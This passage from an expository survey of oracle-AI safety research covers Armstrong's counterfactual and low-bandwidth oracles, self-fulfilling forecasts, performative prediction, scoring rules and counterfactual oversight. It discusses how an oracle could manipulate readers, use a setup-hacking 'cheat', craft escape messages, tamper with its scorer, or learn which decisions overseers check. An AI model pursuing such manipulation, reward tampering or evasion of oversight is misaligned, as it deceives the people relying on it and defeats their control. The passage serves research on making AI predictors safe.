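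Armstrong and O'Rourke mostly ask whether an answer could lead to the oracle's escape. "Fund project 17" may be safe in that sense even if project 17 would produce a dangerous virus. Someone therefore has to certify the consequences of following each answer, and on hard questions that person may know much less than the oracle. In *Contest*, Armstrong claims only that having few answers limits the potential for manipulation. One commenter there noted that the oracle's choice could still be badly biased if a hostile AI was about to arise.

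### Testing advice with chess

People might still benefit from an untrustworthy adviser if they knew when to ignore it. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and two colleagues, including Armstrong, proposed studying this in chess, where programs already play far better than humans. In their setup, a player gets advice from a much stronger oracle that tries to make her either win or lose. She knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one she has.

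To create such oracles, they would train four programs (the player, the friendly oracle, the hostile oracle and the opponent) by the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that mastered board games by playing against itself. The opponent would train separately, with no information that the player has an adviser, because the first questions to a powerful oracle would probably be about the natural world, which doesn't adapt to the presence of an adviser either. Before each move, the oracle could send one suggestion, several, or suggestions with reasons. Varying the length of these messages would test the intuition behind the low-bandwidth design.

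The main measurement would be the probability of friendliness below which the player ignores an oracle. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for people who hope to use oracles than a threshold of 20%. To see whether the advice had any effect, the experimenters could make the player choose a move first and then let her switch only to one that the oracle had suggested.

Sometimes a player should follow advice blindly. Suppose one of ten doors hides a prize and only the oracle knows which. A guess succeeds 10% of the time, so if the oracle has a 15% chance of being friendly, the player should open the door it names. Miller and colleagues would exclude cases like this, along with hopeless chess positions, because they don't test the player's ability to judge advice.

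They also ask whether an oracle can earn trust. Suppose the player opens two doors and the oracle makes a suggestion before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small one and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle can prove itself by naming the great prize first, since a hostile one would never give that much away to win the player's trust. Now suppose another door hides a trap that goes off only if she opens that door second. If the great prize is worth 10 and she loses 100 in the trap, a hostile oracle would give up the prize to get her into the trap, so the first suggestion no longer proves that the oracle is friendly. A record of good advice is therefore weak evidence that an oracle can be trusted on a later question with much higher stakes.

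Shorter messages may also make a friendly oracle less useful. The best move in a chess endgame can look bizarre even to strong players, and an oracle limited to naming the move can't explain it. Longer messages wouldn't fully solve this, because a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can.

Miller and colleagues reported no experiment, and their 2021 workshop version still presented the chess oracles as a proposal. They acknowledged that the training would be useless against an oracle that could completely override its controllers' judgement. They also worried that developers who had outwitted a chess oracle might think they were ready for a much more powerful one.

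People later played a similar game with human advisers, following a suggestion by Yudkowsky. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a LessWrong post, describes a game in which a weak player faced a chess program with help from one honest adviser and two liars. The player won, but he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had mostly given good advice to build trust, and the program's game collapsed before they could exploit that trust. One liar made up a threat to the player's queen to talk him out of a move that all three advisers thought was good. Later analysis showed that the threat was real.

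In a second game, the player was new to chess and all three advisers were much stronger. He lost after following a liar's advice to make a capture that the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder. The larger gap in skill may explain the different result, but the player was also short of time and confused by chess notation. Zane never organised a third game. Both games allowed free discussion over a chat server, so neither tested whether limiting advisers to a few fixed answers would protect the player.

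## Self-confirming predictions and fixed points

Both of Armstrong's designs limit what an oracle can gain by influencing its readers. In a series of online posts in 2019, he also studied what an oracle would do without those limits, when people read every forecast and act on it. If the oracle announces the number x, f(x) is the average outcome that follows. A forecast is a fixed point if f(x) = x, meaning that the average outcome after publishing it equals the forecast. In the 26-company simulation, 10.5 was a fixed point for a company that would otherwise have earned 6.

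Armstrong distinguishes predictions that are true from predictions that are true even if everyone knows them. In Greek myths, prophecies often come true only because people try to escape them.

A fixed point always exists if the outcome f(x) varies continuously with the forecast x and stays within the range of allowed forecasts. The graph of f then starts on or above the diagonal line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line. If f jumps, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast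 is wrong.

### Armstrong's toy problem

Armstrong's oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5 and then observes an outcome y. Its loss is (x − y)². The outcome is random, with mean f(x) and standard deviation s(x), so the expected loss is

(f(x) − x)² + s(x)².

An oracle can therefore lower its loss by predicting the average outcome more accurately or by making the outcome less variable. Armstrong's f equals 2x + 2 for x up to −1, x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, and −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for larger x. The standard deviation is 0 for x up to −2.5, 1 for x between −2.5 and 1, and x for larger x. In a tiny region around x = 2.5, he replaces these values with a cheat, an output that hacks the setup or tricks the humans so that the forecast is exactly right.

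| Forecast x | Average outcome f(x) | Squared miss | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 (the cheat) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Apart from the cheat, the fixed points are −2 and 4. Both forecasts match the average outcome, but the loss at 4 is sixteen times the loss at −2 because the outcome varies more. The best legitimate answer is −2.5, even though it is not a fixed point and leads to −3. An oracle that minimises its loss will accept a small error in exchange for a more predictable outcome. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that pushing the world towards predictability can be very dangerous even if it never reaches a fixed point.

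Armstrong tested four oracles on this problem. The one he calls "deluded" ignores its own influence. It starts with a random number and then announces the average of all the outcomes so far. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs the forecasts settled at 4, and in the rest they fell to −5 and stayed there. If the oracle announces −3, the outcome is −4, which lowers the average and makes the next outcome even lower. When forecasts are above −2, the outcomes tend to exceed them, so the average rises until it reaches 4. About 30% of evenly spread starting points lie below −2, which fits the results. The final loss is 16 or 9, higher than the oracle's losses while it was learning.

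Armstrong adds that the deluded oracle would never settle at 4 if the curve were steeper there. That would be true of a predictor that repeated the latest outcome, but an average over thousands of past turns changes so little each time that it should usually settle anyway.

The low-bandwidth oracle can announce only the eleven whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spends 1,000 turns trying them all and then repeats the one with the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in the others, since both have an expected loss of 1. The high-bandwidth oracle works the same way but can choose among 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart. It tries −2.5, which is the best legitimate answer, but it also tries 2.5, finds that its loss is 0, and announces 2.5 from then on.

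With the counterfactual oracle, an erasure replaces the published number with 0 on one turn in ten. The oracle averages the outcomes of those turns only, and since f(0) = 1, it soon settles on 1. The cheat of answering 2.5 doesn't help it, because no one sees the 2.5 when an erasure happens. When people do see its answer of 1, the average outcome is 2, a gap like the one in the company simulation.

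The problem illustrates how the four oracles differ, but it gives little evidence of how safe a short list is. The low-bandwidth oracle avoided the cheat only because Armstrong placed the cheat between two whole numbers. If he had put it at 2, the oracle would have found it within its first eleven turns.

### The perverse donor

A fixed point can be far from what would have happened without a forecast. In Armstrong's example, a rich donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing over the cheque, he asks the charity to predict the amount. He then tears up the cheque and writes one for £(P − 1), where £P is the charity's prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing. If he wrote £(P + 1) instead, the only accurate prediction would be £2,000,000.

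The accurate prediction would be the same whether the donor adjusted the figure by a penny or by £100, and whatever the amount on the original cheque. If he were also a regulator who could fine the charity, the accurate prediction would be the largest fine he could impose, so there is no limit to how bad a self-confirming outcome can be.

Asking for less precision doesn't help. If any prediction within £1 counts as accurate, every figure from £0 to £2,000,000 qualifies, and the original cheque still makes no difference. If the generous donor gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, no prediction is accurate.

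Armstrong concedes that real donors don't behave like this. Predictions mostly decide events only when the outcome was already finely balanced, as sometimes happens in politics. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose a company earns $100,000 a year in profit, and a trusted AI predicts that next year's profit will be zero. The owner may conclude that disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction true. If the AI predicts $10 million, the owner may search the company's projects for the one gamble that could pay that much and put all the money into it.

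His most extreme example is a predicted profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, the digits give the letters SUPERINT, which the owner takes as advice to build a superintelligence, which then delivers exactly that profit. Armstrong notes that the AI could pick this number even if it had no goal of creating a superintelligence, because the prediction would make itself true.

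One reader objected that a plain sequence predictor could never produce such forecasts, because nothing in its past data resembles them. Armstrong answered that it might learn to gradually, because even routine forecasts change people's behaviour a little, and a predictor that learns which forecasts come true also learns how people respond. This is plausible, but he did not demonstrate it, and his toy oracles are too simple to test it.

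### Fitting the past

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, asked Armstrong whether an ordinary sequence predictor could replace the reward function in the counterfactual design. The conversation led Armstrong to distinguish two kinds of oracle. A forward-looking oracle picks the announcement with the lowest expected loss, taking into account any effect the announcement has on the outcome. A backward-facing oracle fits a function to past data and announces whatever that function gives for the present case, without comparing the effects of different announcements.

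At first Armstrong thought that the backward-facing oracle avoided most of the danger. Suppose that publishing a forecast z always produces the outcome z², so the fixed points are 0 and 1. An oracle that starts at 0.9 gets an outcome of 0.81, lowers its next forecast and drifts towards 0. It would do so even if outcomes near 0 were more variable and so had a higher loss, because it fits its forecasts to past outcomes and doesn't search for the outcome that is easiest to predict.

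This drift is also unlikely to reach a cleverly manipulative forecast. For example, a number could encode a computer program and a convincing message urging people to run it, and the program could then make the number come true. Changing a few digits would break the program, so nearby forecasts don't lead towards that number, and the oracle would have to hit the exact digits by luck.

Armstrong did see another problem, which is that an oracle can create a pattern by predicting it. If publishing a forecast z leads to an outcome of −z³ + 1.5z, the forecasts can settle at about 0.71 or about −0.71. Suppose the early data happen to be high in even hours and low in odd ones. The oracle may infer that the time of day matters and forecast 0.71 in even hours and −0.71 in odd hours. Each forecast then comes true, which confirms the pattern.

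Armstrong later changed his mind about manipulation too. A reader argued that a more capable predictor wouldn't need luck to find the self-confirming program, because it could infer from its data that such a forecast exists. Missing it, the reader argued, would be a failure to generalise, which better machine learning tends to fix. Armstrong accepted that there were smoother routes to manipulation than he had supposed. He concluded that every self-confirming oracle has problems, and that some of these problems can't be neatly classed as manipulation or not.

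Christiano was much less worried. He pointed out that in ordinary training, engineers gather data while some version of the model is already in use, then search for the parameters that best predict those data, rather than the ones that will predict best once people start using them. He agreed that this procedure converges to a fixed point, but asked why that was bad. He wanted to get useful work from machine learning without introducing a powerful optimiser that works against people, and converging to a fixed point doesn't do that.

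The toy problem partly supports both sides. The deluded oracle, which learns roughly as Christiano describes, never found the cheat, whereas the high-bandwidth oracle found it and used it every time. But the deluded oracle also ended up with the worst forecasts of the four, and a charity that used one to deal with the perverse donor would lose £1,000,000 even though nothing had tried to harm it. Christiano's defence also depends on the training method. Another commenter noted that a method that tries many random parameter settings and keeps whichever performs best in use would favour settings that influence the outcome. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to fit data already collected, need not favour them.

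### Retraining and stable models

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave machine learning a general framework for these problems. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where an utterance is performative if saying it carries out an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

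Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that arise once people use the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) its loss on a data point Z. There are two ways for a model to count as best:

- A performatively optimal model minimises its average loss on the data it causes: θ_PO = argmin E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).
- A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it has already caused: θ_PS = argmin E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

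A model is stable if retraining it on its own results leaves it unchanged. In Armstrong's problem, the answers −2 and 4 are stable. The optimal answer is the cheat, or −2.5 if the cheat is removed.

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges to a stable model with nearly minimal loss. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard results of this kind require the data to respond only weakly to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves. When the response is stronger, stable models can still exist but may be very hard to find. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is then PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, which has no known fast general method.

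A stable model may not exist if people act on a threshold, as doctors often do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Suppose patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, they receive the care and 20% die. When engineers retrain the model on those results, it predicts 20%, so patients of this type no longer receive extra care and 90% die. The prediction keeps alternating between 90% and 20% with each retraining.

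A model that minimised its squared error in actual use would predict exactly 70%. That prediction doesn't trigger extra care, so 90% of the patients die, and the expected squared error is 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. Predicting 90% would save most of them but raise the expected squared error to 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.65, so the model scores better by making the prediction that lets more patients die.

Some language models now form similar loops by generating or selecting the data used to train later versions. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory of retraining to these "self-evolving" systems, in which each update changes the future training data as well as the model's predictions. Repeated training on generated text can degrade a model (model collapse), but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* cites several studies in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised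 the loop. This work studies influence through training data, so it bears only indirectly on whether an oracle would learn to manipulate the people who read its forecasts.

### What scoring rules reward

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs when forecasts can't affect outcomes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied forecasts that can affect outcomes. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been announced. They proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which the forecaster scores better by announcing a different forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

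Suppose a bank has a 70% chance of a run if a newspaper's AI forecasts 70%, and every 4 points added to the forecast raise the real chance by 1 point. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 80% raises the real chance to 72.5%, and its expected squared error is 0.075² + 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.205. The AI can therefore lower its expected error by exaggerating, because the higher forecast makes the outcome more certain.

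The recipe for scoring rules given earlier shows how large the exaggeration will be. With a convex function g, the expected score of a forecast o is now g(o) + (f(o) − o) · g′(o). Setting its derivative to zero gives

o − f(o) = f′(o) · g′(o) / g″(o).

The error equals f′, the forecast's influence on the outcome, multiplied by a ratio that depends on the scoring rule. For squared error on a yes-or-no event, the ratio is o − ½, where o is the forecast. With a forecast of 80% and an influence of ¼, the error is 0.3 × ¼ = 0.075, as in the example.

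For events with only two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the influence can make the error as small as desired. If g(o) = e^(ko), the ratio is 1/k everywhere, so with k = 100 the error in the bank example falls to a quarter of a percentage point. But the penalty for a small misstatement then varies enormously. It is proportional to g″(o), so it is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as large at 60% as at 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such small errors has this defect. A model trained with such a rule might predict badly wherever the penalty is small.

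Such a rule also rewards some fixed points more than others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate once published. An honest forecast o earns g(o), which rises with o, so the exponential rule would reward the AI most for the 90% forecast, which makes a run most likely. The designer could reverse this by scoring the chance of no run instead, but would have to know in advance which outcome was better.

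With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. The smallest error bound that any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated influence, the best-scoring forecasts missed the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that errors greater than 5–10% are common in their toy setting. The forecasts in these simulations strongly affected the outcomes, so errors should be smaller for a forecaster few people listen to.

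These errors arise because the forecaster chooses its forecast and the resulting outcome together. Engineers can avoid this by holding the outcome fixed while they adjust the forecast, a technique called a stop-gradient in machine learning. They work out which change would have scored better on the outcome that occurred, publish the new forecast, observe the new outcome and repeat. Under suitable conditions this process converges to a fixed point, as Christiano expected of ordinary training. Oesterheld and colleagues obtained similar results for prediction markets in which no trader has much weight.

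They argue that this could be safer, since the forecasts are honest and the system doesn't choose among fixed points to serve any goal. But the fixed point it reaches can still depend on the first forecast. For the bank with three fixed points, retraining from a first forecast of 55% would bring the forecasts down to 10%, while starting from 65% would send them up to 90%, so the bank's survival would depend on where training happened to start.

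### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting what would follow each possible response. In the pandemic example, the forecast "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues point out that climate scientists do this when they project temperatures for several pollution scenarios.

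A conditional forecast is still open to manipulation, because nobody can check the forecast for an option that people don't take. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a severe jam there, send everyone to Route B and earn a good score for predicting Route B correctly. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

One of their remedies is to subtract an estimate of the outcome's unavoidable randomness from the forecaster's loss, so that choosing a more predictable option gives no advantage. This requires at least two observed outcomes for each option that people take, which rules out one-off questions. It also rewards every fixed point equally. In Armstrong's toy problem, it would remove −2.5's advantage, but −2, 4 and the cheat would all have a loss of 0.

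Hudson has two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the adjusted scores always add up to zero. The decision maker compares the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option with the best one.

Suppose project A would succeed with probability 50% and project B with probability 25%. A lone forecaster scored by squared error has an expected loss of 0.25 if the funder picks A and about 0.19 if the funder picks B. It can lower its loss by claiming that A has only a 20% chance, so that the funder picks B. If two competing forecasters both told this lie, either one could do better by giving the true figure of 50%. The funder would then choose A, and the honest forecaster's expected loss would be 0.3² = 0.09 lower than its rival's. Steering the funder to B gives neither forecaster an advantage, because B is equally easy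 for both to predict.

Hudson proves that this arrangement lets the decision maker always take the best option, and that no scoring rule of a different form can do this without building in preferences about outcomes. Unlike the counterfactual oracle's lottery, the arrangement doesn't require anyone to fund a team at random.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately let the training reward a model for influencing the decision. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the action chosen, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply. The benefit to the decision maker also levelled off early. Models trained to compete kept improving on both measures. Competition also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. When the competitors' forecasts differed slightly, competition did this faster than simply removing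 the incentive to manipulate.

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, although in the simulation competition still worked when the forecasts differed. The list of options also has to be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose. A forecaster could still influence what the diner orders, such as by predicting a disappointing meal so that the diner picks something cheap. Hudson proposes dividing the options more finely, and shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

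## The counterfactual oracle restated as supervised learning

Armstrong described the counterfactual oracle as an agent that maximises a reward. Other researchers noticed that it looks much like ordinary supervised learning, with unusual rules about which examples the system learns from and who sees its answers. Restating it this way makes the design easier to compare with existing training methods. It also makes the drawback clearer, because the oracle learns only from answers that nobody gets to use.

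### Christiano's counterfactual oversight

Christiano had proposed a similar scheme for supervising machines that act too fast for a person to approve every decision. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he imagines a system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Each time it needs guidance, it flips a coin with a very small chance of heads, say 0.001%. A human studies the case only if the coin comes up heads, and may give feedback long after the machine has acted. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say after heads and acts on that prediction.

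At that rate, someone who reviews five decisions a day can cover 500,000, and can spend hours on a choice that the machine made in a second. The predictor only has to match human judgement. Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that would also have happened under human oversight. He keeps some real consultations because the overseer needs practice and the system may need examples.

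A companion post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, compares this with the usual way of building a supervised system, in which engineers label some examples, train the system and then release it. The world may change after the release. The examples may also contain accidental patterns, as when a system that learned to spot faulty parts in one factory has really learned to recognise that factory's lighting. Christiano's remedy is to pick training examples at random from the system's real cases, after it has already made its decision. If the system can't predict the choice, then

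P(case | chosen for training) = P(case),

so the average loss on the labelled cases is a fair estimate of the average loss on all of them. The system can't behave well only when someone is checking, because it can't tell when that is.

This is a guarantee about averages. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 100 of them are bad. Labelling 1% at random will catch one bad decision on average, and there is a 37% chance of catching none. If one of the bad decisions would be catastrophic, it has a 99% chance of going unlabelled.

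The guarantee also requires the choice to be random. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, reports Christiano's suggestion that people review the decisions where feedback would be most informative. His example is a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar alert and is uncertain whether it should have. This makes better use of the reviewers' time, but a clever system could learn which kinds of decision people check.

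Christiano probably published his version before Armstrong published the oracle designs. He last edited the index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which lists *Human in counterfactual loop*, on 2 February 2016, five months before Armstrong presented the abstract of his first draft. But a reader in the 2012 debate over Karnofsky's essay had already suggested most of the basic idea.

Armstrong hides the answer so that it can't influence anyone, while Christiano mainly wants the training cases to resemble the real ones. If the human in Christiano's scheme says what should be done without seeing the machine's choice, the label is independent of that choice. But Christiano also describes an evaluator who rates the system's decisions. Seeing a decision before rating it could sway the evaluator, and random selection doesn't prevent that.

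### Trazzi's objections

In a 2019 critique, Michaël Trazzi, another participant in the online debate, asked how anyone would train a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong's argument shows which answer is best for an oracle that already maximises its reward. Trazzi thought this assumed the hardest problem was solved, because a real system would have to learn from its past questions, answers and rewards.

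He worried most about the start of training. An oracle that gets useful feedback on one question in a hundred has little to learn from, so it may try answers more or less at random. One of them might be a message that persuades its reader to let the oracle out. People would read that message 99 times in 100, and shutting the oracle down first wouldn't help if the message contained the source code for a successor.

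Another participant replied that nothing in training pushes the oracle towards such a message and that the chance of producing one by luck is infinitesimal. If a system typed 100 characters at random, using 26 letters and a space, the odds of producing one particular message would be about 1 in 10¹⁴³. Even if many messages would work, this is hardly the main danger. Trazzi accepted that there was no pressure towards an escape message, but said the risk would matter if erasures were about as rare as such accidents. Nobody would have reason to make erasures that rare. The reply is less reassuring about a system that has already learned from human writing, since its early guesses would be readable prose, but it still wouldn't be aiming for an escape message.

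Trazzi's objection to the zero reward for read answers is more practical. Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price that stays near 100, and readers ignore its forecasts. The oracle learns by averaging the rewards it has received for each forecast. It has forecast 0 fifty times, and none of those answers was erased (a 61% chance), so the average reward is 0. It has also forecast 100 fifty times, and one of those answers was erased. That answer missed by 10 and received a reward of −100, so the average is −2. The oracle now rates 0 above 100, although an erased forecast of 0 would miss by about 100.

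A reader asked why the oracle should receive a zero for those episodes instead of not learning from them. Trazzi agreed that skipping them would solve the problem. From talking to Armstrong, he had the impression that Armstrong thought a zero reward would have the same effect as skipping the update, or would only slow learning down. A zero does have the same effect in training methods where the size of each adjustment is proportional to the reward, because a reward of 0 then changes nothing. Other methods use the zeros as evidence about how good the answers were, as in the example. Armstrong's network for the 26 companies did not have this problem because it learned only from erased episodes.

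Trazzi then argued that little of the design was new. If the oracle learned in a sandbox and engineers froze it before anyone used its answers, this would just be training followed by deployment. The reply, which drew on Christiano's comparison, was that a frozen system can't adapt when the world changes, and that its training cases may differ from its real ones in ways nobody has noticed. Random selection during use addresses both problems, and engineers can still train the oracle on past data first so that it starts out reasonably competent.

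Another reason not to rely on past data alone is that different policies can fit it equally well, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out. If nobody published forecasts in the past, the data can't distinguish an oracle that predicts the outcome without publication from one that predicts what will happen after people read its answer. Erased episodes can distinguish the two. In the 26-company simulation, an oracle that gave the self-confirming forecast of 10.5 instead of 6 would miss by 4.5 whenever its answer was erased, and training would correct it.

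The exchange ended with a clearer account of the original idea, which is that when the system will learn from an episode, no person, and no other system it might manipulate, sees its output until the episode is over. Trazzi agreed that this was exactly the point.

### Dai's version

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, generalized this account in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). According to Dai, the title contains the essentials of the design, provided that the oracle does not influence the labels.

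Dai describes Armstrong's erasure as the selection of an episode for training. A person or a machine finds the correct answer F without seeing the oracle's answer o, a simple program computes a distance such as (o − F)², and training adjusts the oracle to reduce that distance. Answers that people read are not used for training.

People may study the question as closely as they like when they produce the label, as long as they avoid the oracle's answer and anything it has influenced. This makes the design more flexible than a fully automatic scorer. For example, a panel of doctors could provide the correct diagnosis if none of them had seen the oracle's.

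Independent labels are harder to get when several organisations have oracles. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that if each oracle uses its own random draw, the others' forecasts will still be public when one oracle's forecast is erased. Each oracle would therefore learn from outcomes that the others had influenced. With ten oracles and a 1% erasure rate, when one forecast is erased, the chance that the other nine are all erased too is only one in 10¹⁸. If company profits responded to the average published forecast in the way that Armstrong's simulation assumes, ten similar oracles would drift together from 6 towards 10.5, although none of them learned from the effect of its own answer. Sharing a single random draw would prevent this, but rival trading firms would have to agree to lose their forecasts on the same days.

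### Under four lessons a year

Online learning would adapt slowly to changing conditions because the oracle gets few scored examples. With a 1% erasure rate and one question a day, it gets 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 scored answers a year, so collecting a hundred would take about 27 years. If the market it forecasts changes abruptly, there is a 40% chance that the next 90 days will pass without a scored question. Even when one comes, the oracle can't learn from it until it resolves.

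At one question a day, a 10% erasure rate would give about 36 scored answers a year, but people would lose one answer in ten. Asking more questions helps more than raising the rate. With a thousand short-term questions a day, a 1% rate would give ten scored answers daily, which might be enough to keep a forecaster up to date. The design therefore suits frequent questions that resolve quickly much better than rare questions about the distant future, where a capable adviser would be most valuable.

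Christiano expected sophisticated systems to need few direct observations because they could draw on related information. Someone who hears a warehouse manager ask for care with the boxes can predict what the manager will object to without seeing a thousand examples of dropped boxes. An oracle with extensive prior training might likewise need few scored answers. But its good behaviour would then depend mostly on how it generalises from earlier data. The scored answers would be an occasional check, and four checks a year can't reveal much about failures that occur once in a thousand questions.

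Very rare erasures also make people less predictable. *humans get different counterfactuals*, a post about control schemes that depend on tiny probabilities, warns that these schemes need people to behave sensibly when the improbable event occurs. A 1-in-100 event is unusual, but people won't conclude from it that their whole picture of reality is wrong, and they have reason to plan for it.

### The dangers Dai thought remained

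Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their two designs "both safe and useful". Most of the problems he listed affect predictors in general, whether or not anyone hides their answers.

When conditions change, an oracle may give very bad answers until it adjusts, and Dai thought those answers might be malign. With four scored answers a year, the adjustment could take a long time.

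Dai's next concern, which he calls "benign induction", is that an oracle might conclude that it is probably running in a simulation, and that the simulation's operators will change its training signal on a certain date. Suppose it expects them to count the design of a particular machine as the correct answer to every question after 1 June. It would then give that design as its answer after that date to minimise its expected loss. If the oracle is actually in the real world, people will read the design and may build the machine. This could happen even if the oracle has no wish to help the simulators, as long as it expects them to control what counts as correct.

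The same thing could happen without a simulation. If the oracle predicts that a hostile AI or government will control its scorer by the time a question resolves, its best answer is whatever that future controller will reward. Dai called this "reward takeover". Hiding the answer during scored episodes doesn't help, because the oracle prepares every answer as if it will be scored. People who read the 99% of answers that aren't scored would therefore still get answers that serve the hostile controller.

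He also worried about predictions that are only approximately right. Suppose people ask an oracle what advice a trusted expert would give. A system that can't model her exactly might reproduce her knowledge and way of speaking but get her values slightly wrong. Loss measures distance from the right answer, which can be small even when the harm is large. The system could therefore match her advice in 999 cases out of 1,000, have a very low average loss, and still recommend something she would find appalling in the remaining case.

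The last item on his list is inner alignment, the possibility that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its designers scored it on.

### Whether the scorer can be attacked

Dai originally wrote that manipulation and self-confirming predictions can't happen if only a secure automatic system sees the oracle's output during training. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, and that it measures the output of physical equipment, which the oracle might affect. Turner thought that making the scorer very hard to hack would have the same weakness as boxing, because people would still be running a system that is looking for ways to hurt them.

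Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller. A program that subtracts one stored number from another and squares the result gives an attacker far less to work with than a human reader does. The comparison seems right, but Armstrong's model assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, and it is hard to be confident that even a simple program would withstand one. People also can't check whether an erased answer has attacked the scorer, because the answer is kept from them to protect them from manipulation.

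Christiano answered that gradient descent wouldn't push the oracle towards attacking the scorer. Suppose the outcome F does depend somewhat on the answer o. An oracle that chose its answer for its full effect on the squared error would follow the slope

2(o − F)(1 − dF/do),

which includes its influence on the outcome. Supervised training uses only 2(o − F), as the stop-gradient method does, so the oracle gets no credit for changing the outcome. Christiano accepted that an oracle which somehow gave itself a loss of zero would stop being corrected, but he said the same was true of any learned optimiser that tampers with its own training. He thought the problem belonged with inner alignment.

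Dai then worked out what a successful solution would require. Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price of 100. It could do well in several ways:

- It could forecast the price accurately.
- It could alter the scorer's memory so that the recorded error is 0, whatever the price turns out to be.
- It could get out of its box and trade until the price really is 100.

A system that cares about the true distance between its answer and the price has no reason to alter the scorer's memory. But Dai realised in a second comment that it would still gain by moving the price. The designers need a system that minimises the true distance while acting as if it had no influence on the price, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could reliably produce one. All these systems give the same answers when they have no chance to cheat, so the designers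 can't use scored episodes to tell them apart. Dai added a note to his original claim saying he had changed his mind.

Turner's objection therefore applies most strongly to a system that is already searching for ways to lower its recorded loss. Supervised training has an advantage over reinforcement learning because it doesn't directly reward that search, but it doesn't rule out such a system emerging.

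### Rewarding only the direct effect

One reply to Trazzi proposed doing without erasures, zero rewards and shutdowns. An answer affects its own score directly, because the scorer compares it with the outcome, and it may also affect the score indirectly, by changing what people do and therefore the outcome. The reply proposed rewarding only the first effect, which Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, calls the natural direct effect.

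Let F(∅) be the outcome if the oracle says nothing. The natural direct effect of an answer o is

E[S(F(∅), o)] − E[S(F(∅), ∅)],

where S is the score. The second term doesn't depend on the answer, so the oracle does best by forecasting the outcome that would follow silence. For the company that would earn 6 without publication, it should say 6. The direct-effect rule gives the same answer as Armstrong's erasures, without hiding any answers once the system is in use.

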